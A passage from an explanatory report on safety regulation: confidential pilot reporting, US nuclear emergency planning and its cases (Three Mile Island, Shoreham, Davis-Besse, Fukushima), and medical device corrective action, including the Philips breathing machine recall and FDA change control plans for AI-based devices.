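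The FAA also refused to let Boeing expand MAX production, whereas it had allowed deliveries to continue after the Lion Air crash. The 2024 fault came from the factory, so this restriction dealt with a cause as well as its effects. FLYING reports that the inspector general still judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production lines "not effective".

### Confidential reports from pilots

All these measures began after an accident or a dangerous failure in flight. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 with FAA funding, is meant to find faults earlier. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports of errors and hazards. NASA's analysts remove anything that could identify the sender, add the report to a public database and alert those who can fix a problem.

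A 1974 crash showed why this was needed. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misread an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA first ran a reporting scheme itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over. FAA rules now forbid the agency from using the reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the sender or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional, the sender filed the report within ten days and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in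 the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. The limits stop people from using the scheme to escape punishment for recklessness, but still let them report honest mistakes at little risk.

Several US pilots used the reporting system to complain about the MAX in November 2018, and one captain called the flight manual almost criminally insufficient. These complaints came after the first crash, when pilots had learned that MCAS existed. Pilots who had never heard of MCAS could hardly have reported a flaw in its design. According to the House committee, the FAA had arranged by March 2020 for its administrator to receive regular summaries of pilots' complaints from the reporting system.

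Confidential reporting is also slow, so it suits hazards that recur over weeks or months, such as a confusing instruction on an approach. The Lion Air crew who landed in Jakarta on 28 October needed to warn the mechanics that night, and the maintenance log was their only way to do it.

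## Nuclear power: emergency plans as a condition of the licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to consider emergencies before a reactor starts, whereas the FAA had to decide about the MAX while airlines were flying it. The NRC may not license a plant to operate until it finds "reasonable assurance" that the plant and the authorities around it can and will protect people in a radiological emergency. That condition dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, when officials disagreed over who should evacuate.

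### Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped at one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, and a relief valve stuck open, letting cooling water escape for more than two hours. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Plant staff declared a general emergency, the highest level, at 7:24. When they called the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an answering service took the call because the office had not opened and the duty officer was on the way to work.

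The worst confusion came on the third day. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour above the plant's vent stack during a short release. Staff at NRC headquarters had just calculated that a release they feared would expose people on the ground to 1,200 millirem an hour. They took the matching figure as confirmation and advised the state to evacuate people within ten miles. Governor Dick Thornburgh rang the NRC's chairman, who said an evacuation was unnecessary. Thornburgh told people within ten miles to stay indoors, and about two hours later he advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. That advice covered a few thousand people, but about 144,000 left, about 40 per cent of the people within 15 miles.

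Little radiation had escaped. If more had escaped, the surrounding communities would have had almost no detailed plans to follow. The NRC had required the plant to plan for an area of about two miles. By the weekend, officials in six counties were improvising an evacuation out to 20 miles, an area with 650,000 people, 13 hospitals and a prison.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) recommended that no new plant get an operating licence until FEMA had approved the state's emergency plan. The NRC's *Emergency Planning* rules, issued in August 1980, largely adopted this recommendation. FEMA now judges state and county plans, while the NRC judges the plant's own plan and makes the final decision. In a licensing case, FEMA's finding stands unless someone proves it wrong, according to section 50.47 in the eCFR.

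### Sixteen standards and two zones

Section 50.47(b) sets sixteen planning standards. Most of them apply both to the plant and to the authorities around it.

| Subject | What the standards require (number in the rule) |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Assigned duties for every organisation (1), enough staff on each shift (2), arrangements for outside help (3), named people who keep the plan up to date (16) |
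| Warning | A standard set of emergency classes (4), procedures for notifying authorities and the public (5), working communications (6), information for residents in advance (7), methods for estimating a release (9) |
| Equipment | Emergency facilities and equipment (8) |
| Protection | Choices such as evacuation and shelter (10), dose control for emergency workers (11), care for contaminated casualties (12), plans for recovery and return (13) |
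| Practice | Exercises and drills, with correction of the faults they reveal (14), training (15) |

The rules also set two emergency planning zones around a large reactor. Within about ten miles, people might inhale radioactive material or be exposed to radiation from the passing cloud, so officials must be ready to evacuate or shelter them at once. Out to about 50 miles, the main danger is contaminated food, milk and water, so officials have more time to act. Both distances are based on a government study from December 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident.

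### From an instrument reading to a siren

Plants sort emergencies into four classes of rising severity: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each class has triggers called emergency action levels. In the industry's standard scheme, which the NRC has endorsed, many of these triggers depend on the condition of the three barriers that keep radioactive material in: the metal tubes around the fuel, the cooling system and the containment building. The plant declares an alert if either of the first two is damaged, a site area emergency if any two barriers have failed or are under threat, and a general emergency if two have failed and the third has failed or is under threat.

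Appendix E of the same regulations, reproduced by CustomsMobile, sets the time limits. The plant must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of its instruments showing that a trigger has been reached, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring it. In the most urgent cases, those authorities should be able to alert the public within about 15 more minutes. In the following invented accident, each step takes as long as the rules allow.

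| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | A pipe breaks, and instruments show the reactor losing cooling water |
| 14:15 | The shift manager declares an alert |
| 14:30 | The state and county have the news and begin to staff their emergency centres |
| 14:50 | Thermometers above the core show that the fuel tubes are failing |
| 15:05 | The shift manager declares a site area emergency |
| 15:20 | The state and county hear of it, and prepare sirens, buses and roadblocks |
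| 15:30 | Pressure in the containment building passes a set value |
| 15:45 | The plant declares a general emergency |
| 16:00 | The state and county have the plant's recommendation: evacuate everyone within two miles, and out to five miles downwind |
| 16:15 | Sirens sound, phones receive alerts and radio stations broadcast instructions |

The public hears of the emergency within 45 minutes of the last reading. The first time limit starts when the reading is available in the control room, even if nobody has noticed it, so a plant can't gain time by being slow to understand it. The shift manager can declare the emergency without asking anyone. The lower emergency classes also bring people to their posts early, much as the early "alert 3" did at Sioux City.

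The plant only recommends an evacuation, and state or local officials order it. Clearing the zone can then take many hours. Each plant has to estimate how long, but the NRC sets no maximum.

### Exercises with an outside examiner

Every two years the plant, the state and the counties rehearse their response to an accident together. Controllers feed invented readings to the control room staff, who must classify the emergency and notify the authorities. NRC inspectors assess the plant's performance, and FEMA assesses the state and counties. At least once every eight years, the exercise must also cover food and water in the 50-mile zone.

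If an exercise reveals a fault that FEMA finds serious enough to put residents at risk, the authority concerned has 120 days to correct it, usually by repeating that part of the exercise. If the NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the public can be protected in an emergency, and the deficiencies remain four months later, it must decide whether to shut the reactor down. A written agreement between the NRC and FEMA covers how they handle these cases, as well as reviews after a hurricane or other disaster has damaged roads, sirens or other things the plan depends on.

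Few industries have exercises this demanding. But participants usually know the date well in advance, and no exercise can evacuate the people who actually live in a ten-mile zone.

### Shoreham: a finished plant without a county

The Long Island Lighting Company began building the Shoreham plant in 1973, on the north shore of Long Island, New York. Construction was well advanced by the time the 1980 rules were introduced. In February 1983 Suffolk County's legislature voted 15 to 1 that no plan could evacuate residents safely, and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

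The company then wrote its own plan, under which its employees would direct traffic and advise the public. A state court ruled that a private company had no power to do this. FEMA observed an exercise in 1986, held without the state and county taking part, and NRC judges later found fundamental flaws in the plan.

In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to assume that state and local officials would do their best in a real emergency, even if they had refused to plan for one. The NRC's *Regulations, Guidance, and Generic Communications* still lists this as the "Realism Rule". In practice, it lets the NRC accept a company's plan without those officials' signatures. The NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar so that it could be closed. Shoreham had cost about $6 billion and never sold any electricity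 commercially, and Long Island's customers paid for it through their bills for decades.

The county's argument had merit, because Long Island is narrow and people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to reach the mainland. But a licence condition that depends on other people's cooperation gives them something close to a veto. A county that disliked the plant for other reasons, such as its cost, could have made the same argument, and the rule gave the NRC no way to tell which reason was behind the objection.

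Refusing to take part in emergency planning was a weaker veto than the Shoreham case suggests. Massachusetts refused to plan for the Seabrook plant, across the border in New Hampshire, but the NRC relied on the owners' own plan and licensed it in 1990. Seabrook still runs. Shoreham's owner gave up under political and financial pressure, after the NRC had removed the legal obstacle.

The dispute was so expensive because a plant needs its emergency plan for the operating licence, which comes after the owner has spent nearly all the money. By then, a regulator is also under heavy pressure to grant it.

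### Davis-Besse: a repair programme that didn't repair

Criterion XVI of Appendix B, the NRC's quality assurance rules, requires licensed plants to identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality" promptly. For significant conditions, they must also find the cause, prevent a repeat and report to management. In ISO 9000 terms, fixing a fault is a "correction" and removing its cause is "corrective action", which Criterion XVI requires only for significant conditions. Whoever decides whether a fault is significant therefore determines whether the plant must address its cause.

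At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the owner, FirstEnergy, got that decision wrong for years. The reactor's cooling water contained boric acid, which can corrode ordinary steel if it leaks. In March 2002 workers found that acid from a cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a cavity about the size of a football. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the water, which was at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

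Staff had reported boric acid on the lid during refuelling in 1996, 1998 and 2000, and had never removed all of it. Engineers had proposed larger openings for inspecting the lid in 1990, but managers kept postponing the work. By late 2001, rust-coloured dust was clogging the filters on radiation monitors so quickly that workers were changing them every day or two, though they normally lasted weeks. Staff used the plant's corrective action programme to replace the filters and clean the air coolers, but they closed the reports without finding out where the rust was coming from.

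The NRC also had a chance to stop it. In August 2001 it asked plants of this type about cracked nozzles and wanted the most vulnerable plants inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling, in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until 16 February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had made that decision largely to spare the company money. The plant stayed shut for two years, and the NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine it had ever imposed.

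NEI's *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants*, a fact sheet from the industry's trade body, points out that NRC inspectors work at every plant and can go anywhere in it. Davis-Besse had such inspectors too, but their access did not help much because neither they nor the staff connected the separate warning signs.

The weakness persists. In 2022 the inspector general examined how four plant owners handled counterfeit parts and found that three did not track them in their corrective action programmes, according to the *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), a filing by eleven states. Some owners did not use the word "counterfeit", and investigations of failed parts were infrequent.

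### Fukushima and the limits of the plan

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the grid supply to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the plant, which was protected against waves of roughly six metres. The water disabled nearly all the emergency generators and much of the battery power. Operators lost their instruments and restored some of them with car batteries, but three reactors melted down.

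Before the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, Japanese safety guidance did not require plants to consider a long loss of power, because engineers were expected to restore it soon. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but had ordered more study instead of building defences. The emergency plan for the area outside the plant also failed. The government's local command centre, five kilometres away, lost most of its communications and had no filters against radioactive dust, so its staff had to abandon it after four days. Detailed planning covered only the area within ten kilometres of the plant, but the government ordered evacuations out to three kilometres, then ten, then 20, all within 24 hours. Some people moved several times, and some fled north-west, along the path of the worst contamination.

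On 16 March the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay at least 50 miles from the plant, five times the distance within which its own rules require evacuation planning.

In 2012 the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for the loss of all normal power and cooling, whatever the cause, and in 2019 it made the orders a permanent rule, 10 CFR 50.155. Plants first rely on installed equipment such as batteries, then on portable pumps and generators kept at the site, and finally on outside help. The industry keeps spare sets of equipment in Memphis and Phoenix and aims to deliver them anywhere in the country within 24 hours. Plants don't need to predict the next accident, because the same portable equipment is useful after a flood, a fire or an event nobody has thought of.

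But the portable equipment has to survive the same disaster. The 2019 rule requires it to be protected against floods and earthquakes as severe as those the plant was designed for. NRC staff had wanted to use newer hazard estimates, which were higher at many sites. The commissioners rejected that by three votes to two, and the majority preferred to deal with the new estimates plant by plant. The rule requires training but not regular drills with the equipment.

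### Deaths from the evacuation

Fukushima Prefecture has certified more than 2,300 "disaster-related deaths"; the earthquake and tsunami killed roughly 1,600 people there directly. The figure comes from bereaved families' applications for condolence payments. For each application, a local panel decides whether exhaustion, interrupted medical care or life in temporary housing contributed to the death. Most of the people whose deaths were certified this way were over 65.

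This total includes some people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, so it is not a count of deaths from the nuclear evacuation alone. Panels in the neighbouring prefectures of Miyagi and Iwate certified about one such death for every ten direct deaths. At that rate Fukushima would have had about 160. The nuclear accident probably accounts for most of the other 2,100 or so, but the comparison is rough because panels may have applied different standards and people from the evacuated towns were away from home for much longer.

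The early deaths are easier to attribute to the evacuation. About 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes within 20 kilometres had died by the end of March, many of them during or soon after the move. Patients from Futaba Hospital, less than five kilometres from the plant, spent hours on buses without proper care. Among residents of five evacuated nursing homes in Minamisoma, the death rate over the following year was about 2.7 times what it had been before.

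By contrast, the UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute to radiation from the accident. The evacuation may still have been justified. The committee estimated that it spared some adults up to about 50 millisieverts, about as much as several CT scans, and on the first night nobody knew how large the release would be. But frail patients would probably have been safer staying indoors for a few days with staff and supplies than being evacuated by bus.

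### Smaller zones and looser rules

The harm done by evacuation has become an argument for changing the US rules. In July 2025 the NRC said it would consider requiring that protective actions in a general emergency be likely to do more good than harm. The agency accepts that long displacement can cause extra deaths among vulnerable people, as PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* notes.

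The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2020) argued that the existing rules did not account for advances in reactor design. A small reactor contains less radioactive material, and many designs would release it more slowly in an accident. Since December 2023, small and non-water-cooled reactors have been able to use a performance-based alternative, 10 CFR 50.160, under which the owner has to show that it can carry out the response but has more freedom over how. The planning zone then varies by reactor, covering the area where people might receive more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts) in four days and where officials would need to take immediate, pre-planned action to protect them. If that area ends at the plant's fence, the NRC does not require an approved plan for the surroundings.

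The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, proposed in July 2026 in response to a presidential order, would extend this approach to every reactor.

| | Rules in force | Proposal of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based rules | Small and non-water-cooled reactors | Any reactor, as an option |
| Zone for immediate action | About 10 miles for large reactors | Generally about 2 to 10 miles, or the site boundary for reactors below 300 megawatts of heat |
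| Zone for food and water | About 50 miles for large reactors | No fixed zone, but the plan must cover the danger |
| State and local plans | The applicant submits them | The applicant describes how it has coordinated with the authorities |
| Exercise before start-up | Within two years of the licence or first fuel loading | No fixed period |
| Review of the whole programme by people who do not run it | Required | Dropped, because NRC inspections cover it |

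A two-mile circle has one twenty-fifth of the area of a ten-mile circle, so the change could exclude most of the people now covered by plans for immediate evacuation. The NRC argues that decades of research show that the 1978 study was too cautious, and that a plant's emergency plan could still support a wider response if an accident required one. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026).

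The agency also points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends a zone of only about two to three miles for precautionary action around large reactors. This is the IAEA's innermost zone. It also recommends preparing urgent measures out to about 9 to 19 miles (15 to 30 kilometres), which is closer to the present American rule.

Edwin Lyman, who works on nuclear safety at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, had already called the rule for small reactors "reckless" in *NRC's Risky Rule Change Ignores History* (2023). He argued that past disasters had shown that a workable plan is the key to saving lives. The group also objects to cuts at the NRC, and its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* reports that the agency has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response.

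The attorneys general are less opposed to the idea itself. They accept that planning should follow risk, and Illinois, which gets more than half its electricity from nuclear plants, supports modernisation. They object that vague descriptions of coordination would replace binding agreements on who will monitor radiation, train staff and hold exercises, and that local taxpayers might have to pay for work that plant owners now support. They also want affected governments to have the power to approve changes. The proposal partly provides this, since an existing plant would need the agreement of state, local and tribal authorities before it could apply for a different zone.

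There is a strong case for a smaller planning zone around a reactor that can't release much radioactive material, but a weaker one for also dropping the requirement to submit local plans. Hospital patients died after the Fukushima accident partly because nobody had worked out how to move them or care for them where they were. A better plan might have helped the patients at Futaba Hospital. A smaller planning zone would not have, because the hospital was already well inside the existing one.

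The proposal would also no longer require a preliminary emergency plan with an application to build. The NRC says these documents often contain little more than headings and placeholders, which is a fair reason to drop them. But Shoreham's owner would have benefited from a serious check before it spent the money to build the plant.

Nieh said in July that the commissioners might consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In October the agency finalised its first major reactor rule under the presidential order, but that rule concerned test data from government demonstration reactors, as *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports. The emergency planning changes were still a proposal.

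## Medical devices: corrective action and the Philips breathing machine recall

In June 2021 Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Royal Philips, recalled about 15 million breathing machines because the foam inside them could crumble into the air patients breathed. The company had found foam particles in a returned machine in 2010. Medical device makers must run a corrective action programme, as nuclear plants do. Philips had one but did not open a formal investigation of the foam until 2019.

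### The corrective action routine

The industry calls the routine CAPA, short for corrective and preventive action. In a hypothetical example, a company makes infusion pumps, which drip medicine into a patient's vein. A nurse reports that a pump stopped during the night, and a clerk files the complaint under the code "unexpected stop". Every month an analyst compares the number of complaints under each code with the number of pumps in use. When unexpected stops rise from two per 10,000 pumps to six, they pass a limit the company set in advance, and the company opens a formal investigation.

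Engineers then look for the root cause and find that a new supplier's battery connector works loose. The company switches to a connector with a clip and checks which of its other products use the old one. Over the next six months it verifies that the repaired pumps stop less often and that the clip has not caused a new fault. Senior managers regularly review all open cases, because only they can approve an expensive redesign or a recall.

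On 2 February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed its rules for correcting and preventing device faults to incorporate ISO 13485, the international quality standard for device makers (FDA, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, 2026). Clause 8.5.2, on corrective action, requires a company to review faults, including complaints, find their causes, decide whether to act, record what it does and check that the action worked without making the device less safe. The company must act without undue delay and in proportion to the effects of the fault. Clause 8.5.3 requires similar steps for faults that have not yet appeared.

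The older US rule, which applied throughout the Philips case, already required companies to analyse complaints and verify their fixes, but it did not mention speed. It also exempted reports of management reviews and internal audits from FDA inspection, but the new regulation ends that exemption. Neither version sets the number of complaints at which a company must open an investigation, so each company still chooses its own threshold.

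### Reporting deadlines and recall classes

Device makers also have to tell regulators about injuries and repairs. The main US deadlines are in parts 803 and 806 of the FDA's regulations, and the European ones are in the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

| Rule | Who reports | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, part 803 | Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again | 30 days |
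| US, part 803 | Manufacturer | An event that calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | 5 working days |
| US, part 803 | Hospital or similar facility | A death (to the FDA and the manufacturer) or serious injury (to the manufacturer) | 10 working days |
| US, part 806 | Manufacturer or importer | A repair or removal meant to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days after starting it |
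| EU | Manufacturer | A serious threat to public health | 2 days |
| EU | Manufacturer | A death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health | 10 days |
| EU | Manufacturer | Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The EU's AI Act uses the same periods of 2, 10 and 15 days for incidents involving high-risk AI systems. All these deadlines are maximums, and most start when the company learns of the event. They do little good if the employee who reads a complaint decides it describes ordinary dust.

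In the US, a medical device recall can mean either repairing a device on site or taking it back. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. Class I covers devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Class II covers devices where any harm would probably be temporary or reversible, or where serious harm is unlikely. Class III covers faults that are not likely to harm anyone, such as a wrong expiry date on a package.

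Section 7.59 of the FDA's regulations advises companies to keep an up-to-date written recall plan, mark products so that they can identify a faulty batch, and keep records of where they sent it. This is guidance, whereas the law requires the airports and nuclear plants in earlier sections to have emergency plans.

### Eleven years of foam complaints

Most of the recalled machines treat sleep apnoea, a disorder in which people repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, by blowing air through a mask to keep the throat open. Others are ventilators, which some patients need to stay alive. Philips had lined the machines with polyester-based polyurethane foam to make them quieter. The company had more than 500 reports of contamination by the end of 2014, according to *Philips Kept Warnings About Dangerous CPAPs Secret*, an investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette.

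In 2015 a sister company in Japan began replacing parts of its ventilators because the foam was breaking down. Philips Respironics knew but did not investigate. According to an FDA (2022) notice to the company, its representatives later said they had attributed the repairs to "cultural differences regarding response to complaints". Philips did ask its foam supplier about the problem that autumn, and in August 2016 the supplier warned that the foam could break down in as little as a year in hot, humid conditions. A laboratory test that month found the same weakness, and another in November pointed to a possible fix, a different polyurethane foam that resisted heat and humidity far better.

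Philips took no corrective action until April 2018, when complaints from Australia led it to open a preliminary investigation. The investigation covered only its Trilogy ventilators, although the company had also received about 80 complaints about foam in its sleep apnoea machines. It closed after ten weeks. Philips introduced a schedule for replacing the foam parts in the ventilators, and that August it decided to keep using the same type of foam. The new foam would eventually break down too, so in ISO 9000 terms replacing it was a correction that left the cause in place.

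FDA inspectors reported serious faults in the risk assessment behind that decision (FDA, 2021). The assessment rated harm as unlikely. Once harm had occurred, the company's form allowed that rating only for an isolated case, but Philips had 17 cases. Philips also assumed that patients' airways would filter out the particles as healthy airways do, but people who need a ventilator often don't have healthy lungs. Neither the inspection findings nor the 2022 notice was a final ruling that Philips had broken the law.

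In December 2018 another test showed the foam disintegrating after two weeks of simulated ageing. Philips opened a formal CAPA investigation in June 2019. From January 2020, senior managers discussed the foam at every management review, but they took no further corrective action until April 2021, when the company told the FDA it planned to act. Philips told ProPublica that complaints had been limited, that it had evaluated them case by case, and that it realised in early 2021 that the problem could be significant.

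### How many complaints there were

Estimates of the number of complaints range from 3 to 222,000, depending on who counted and how.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3 | Reports about foam in Trilogy ventilators that Philips found when it searched the FDA's database in early 2021 |
| 17 | Cases in the 2018 investigation of Trilogy ventilators |
| 30 | Reports linked to foam that Philips sent the FDA between 2011 and April 2021 |
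| 110 | Complaints from 2014 to 2017 that Philips confirmed, in 2021, were about foam |
| 1,254 | Complaints from 2014 to April 2021 that Philips confirmed were about foam |
| Over 3,700 | Complaints that ProPublica says Philips withheld from the FDA over 11 years |
| Over 222,000 | Complaints since 2008 containing any of eight keywords, such as "particles", "black" or "airway" |

The largest figure comes from the FDA's inspection. Medtech Insight's *'A Very Broad Search'* reports that the chief executive of Royal Philips at the time objected to it as the result of a very broad search. His objection is reasonable, because the word "airway" could appear in a complaint about almost anything a breathing machine does. The smallest figure is also wrong. At least 14 of the 17 cases from 2018 had matching reports to the FDA, so a search that found three missed most of the cases Philips already knew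 about.

Even the 1,254 confirmed complaints amount to only about one for every 12,000 machines recalled. Philips says it evaluated complaints case by case. That makes a fault like this easy to miss, because an employee handling one complaint sees one dirty machine, and the pattern appears only when someone adds the complaints up. Philips has since told the FDA that it will use better statistical methods to look for trends.

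### Where the routine failed

The routine failed first at the step where complaints should have led to a formal investigation. Patients and hospitals had reported the problem, and engineers had found the likely cause by 2016. But Philips opened each case as a preliminary request, which became a formal CAPA investigation only if a review board or its delegates approved it, and the 2018 request never became one.

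The later steps depended on that decision. Nobody checked whether the new maintenance schedule worked, or whether sleep apnoea machines had the same fault. Philips told the FDA that under its revised procedures the same complaints would lead to a formal investigation, which would cover other products and check whether the fix worked. Staff at Davis-Besse kept replacing clogged filters, and Philips likewise dealt with a symptom under a procedure that did not require anyone to remove the cause.

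Management review also failed, and that failure is harder to attribute to paperwork. The head of the business and the head of quality attended every review from January 2020 and had the authority to act, but took 15 months to do so. ProPublica's reporting, based partly on accounts from anonymous former employees, suggests that the company was protecting its bestselling products. The FDA documented the delay but did not establish a motive.

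Philips also failed to report the 2018 maintenance schedule to the FDA, according to the inspection. If it had done so within the ten working days that part 806 allows, the agency would have learned of the foam problem by the end of June 2018, three years before the recall. The report might also have led the agency to ask for complaints it had not received.

### Reported deaths and disputed harm

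Between April 2021 and September 2023, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports linked to the foam, including 561 reports of deaths, according to its *Problems Reported with Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* (2024). These reports do not prove that the foam killed anyone. Companies, doctors and patients can submit them, often without evidence that the device caused the illness. Millions of people used these machines, and roughly 10,000 of every million Americans in their early sixties die each year from all causes. The number of reports also depends heavily on publicity. Philips had submitted only 30 reports, none mentioning an injury, in the ten years before it approached the FDA.

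In hazard evaluations before the recall, Philips concluded that the foam could cause life-threatening or permanent injury in a reasonable worst case. Some laboratory tests had found that the foam could cause mutations in cells, which can lead to cancer. After further testing, the company concluded in 2023 that its sleep apnoea machines were not expected to cause "appreciable harm". The FDA asked for more tests that October and did not change its health advice, according to FDA's *CDRH Provides Update on Philips' June 2021 Recall*. Philips (2026) reports that those tests are complete and support its conclusion, while testing of the ventilators continues.

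If Philips is right, the foam may have harmed few people or none. That would not justify the delay, because the company did not have those results when it was deciding whether to act. It kept selling the machines despite complaints, a supplier's warning and several worrying tests.

### Five years of repairs

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because passengers could take another plane, but patients could not simply stop using a ventilator. Even people with sleep apnoea faced risks if they gave up treatment, and the FDA advised them to consult their doctors. One large manufacturer was repairing old machines instead of selling new ones, and the FDA listed sleep apnoea machines as in short supply from September 2021 to July 2023.

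Philips planned to finish most repairs and replacements in about a year. But in March 2022, nine months into the recall, the FDA ordered the company to notify patients and suppliers because its earlier efforts to do so had been inadequate, according to the agency's timeline (FDA, 2024). Doctors and patient groups also warned that replacing machines first-come, first-served could leave the patients at greatest risk waiting.

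Some repairs introduced new faults. Philips had replaced the old foam with silicone foam, but in November 2022 it told the FDA that the new foam could come loose in repaired Trilogy ventilators and block the air inlet. Some repaired sleep apnoea machines had wrong or duplicate serial numbers, so they could run on another patient's prescription or deliver no treatment. In April 2023 the FDA corrected the company's progress figures. Philips's website counted 2.46 million "new replacement devices and repair kits", but this included kits the company had sent only to its own repair centres.

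In April 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to the *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction*, the defendants, including Roy Jakobs, by then the chief executive of Royal Philips, agreed to it "without admitting" the government's allegations. The decree restricts production and sales of new machines at several US sites until Philips meets the FDA's requirements. Philips must also carry out a repair plan agreed with the agency and hire independent experts to check its work. ProPublica's *After Recall, Philips Must Launch New Safeguards in DOJ Agreement* reports that the company also faces five years of regular inspections and must pay part of its revenue to the government.

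Philips' *Voluntary Recall Information* says the company has dealt with 99 per cent of "actionable" registrations for sleep apnoea machines worldwide. That figure excludes machines that were never registered. The ventilator repairs were still under way in May 2026, almost five years after the recall began.

### How well recalls work

Device recalls often stay open for years, though the slow repairs at Philips were unusual in scale. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 3,934 recalls that began between October 2019 and September 2024, all of which manufacturers started voluntarily. The FDA has ordered only four device recalls since it gained that power in 1990, the last in 1992, whereas the FAA routinely issues airworthiness directives.

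The FDA has become faster at deciding how dangerous a fault is. For Class I recalls, the average time from start to classification fell from 45 working days in 2020 to 32 in 2024. That is still more than six weeks, so in November 2024 the agency began issuing early alerts for some kinds of high-risk device. In one case it warned the public three working days after the recall started.

Closing a recall takes much longer. The FDA closes one when it decides that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts to remove or repair the devices. The Class I recalls that had closed by the time of the audit took an average of 632 working days, or about two and a half years. The true average is probably longer, because only 98 of the 350 had closed. Some of the delay comes from the FDA, which aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work but missed that target 74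 per cent of the time.

These figures measure how recalls are administered, not how many dangerous devices are still in use. Manufacturers do not have to confirm in every recall that customers received the warning and acted on it. FDA officials told GAO that they often skip in-person checks and reviews of companies' progress reports because they lack staff. A hiring freeze in 2025 stopped the agency from filling three new posts on its recall team. The FDA also cannot make a manufacturer change its plan for a voluntary recall without starting the slow process of ordering a recall. GAO recommended that the health department work out how many staff the FDA needs and whether the agency needs more power over recall plans. The department accepted the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

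### Approving software changes in advance

A manufacturer can repair software without collecting the machines, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new application to the FDA. This is awkward for AI-based devices, which developers may want to retrain often. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain future changes when it first approves the device, so the company can make them later without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

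Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a company that sells software for flagging collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might have a plan that allows it to retrain the software on images from more hospitals. The company would have to test each version on 1,000 X-rays kept out of training, 200 of which show a collapsed lung. Forty of those 200 would come from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move.

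The company may release only updates that find at least 184 of the 200 collapsed lungs, including at least 36 of the 40 on portable X-rays, and raise no more than 80 false alarms on the other 800 images. The assessment explains how these limits protect patients from missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.

| Version | Collapsed lungs found (of 200) | Found on portable X-rays (of 40) | False alarms (of 800) | Result |
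|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 186 | 37 | 76 | Approved by the FDA |
| First update | 190 | 38 | 70 | Company releases it |
| Second update | 192 | 34 | 66 | Company keeps the first update |

The second update is better overall but worse for the sickest patients, so the company cannot release it. The drop from 38 to 34 could be chance, since it involves only four X-rays. A fixed limit will sometimes block a good update because of chance, but it stops the company from explaining away a bad result after seeing it. Testing repeatedly on the same images is also a problem because developers may gradually tune the software to them.

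If hospitals report that the software misses collapsed lungs in patients with pacemakers, the company can retrain it on more X-rays of such patients and release the update as soon as it passes the tests. The company still has to record the complaints and find the cause, and it must report the change to the FDA within ten working days if it made the change to reduce a risk to health. If it wants the software to also detect broken ribs, it has to submit a new application, because the FDA approved the plan only for collapsed lungs.

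## Deepwater Horizon: an approved plan that did not work

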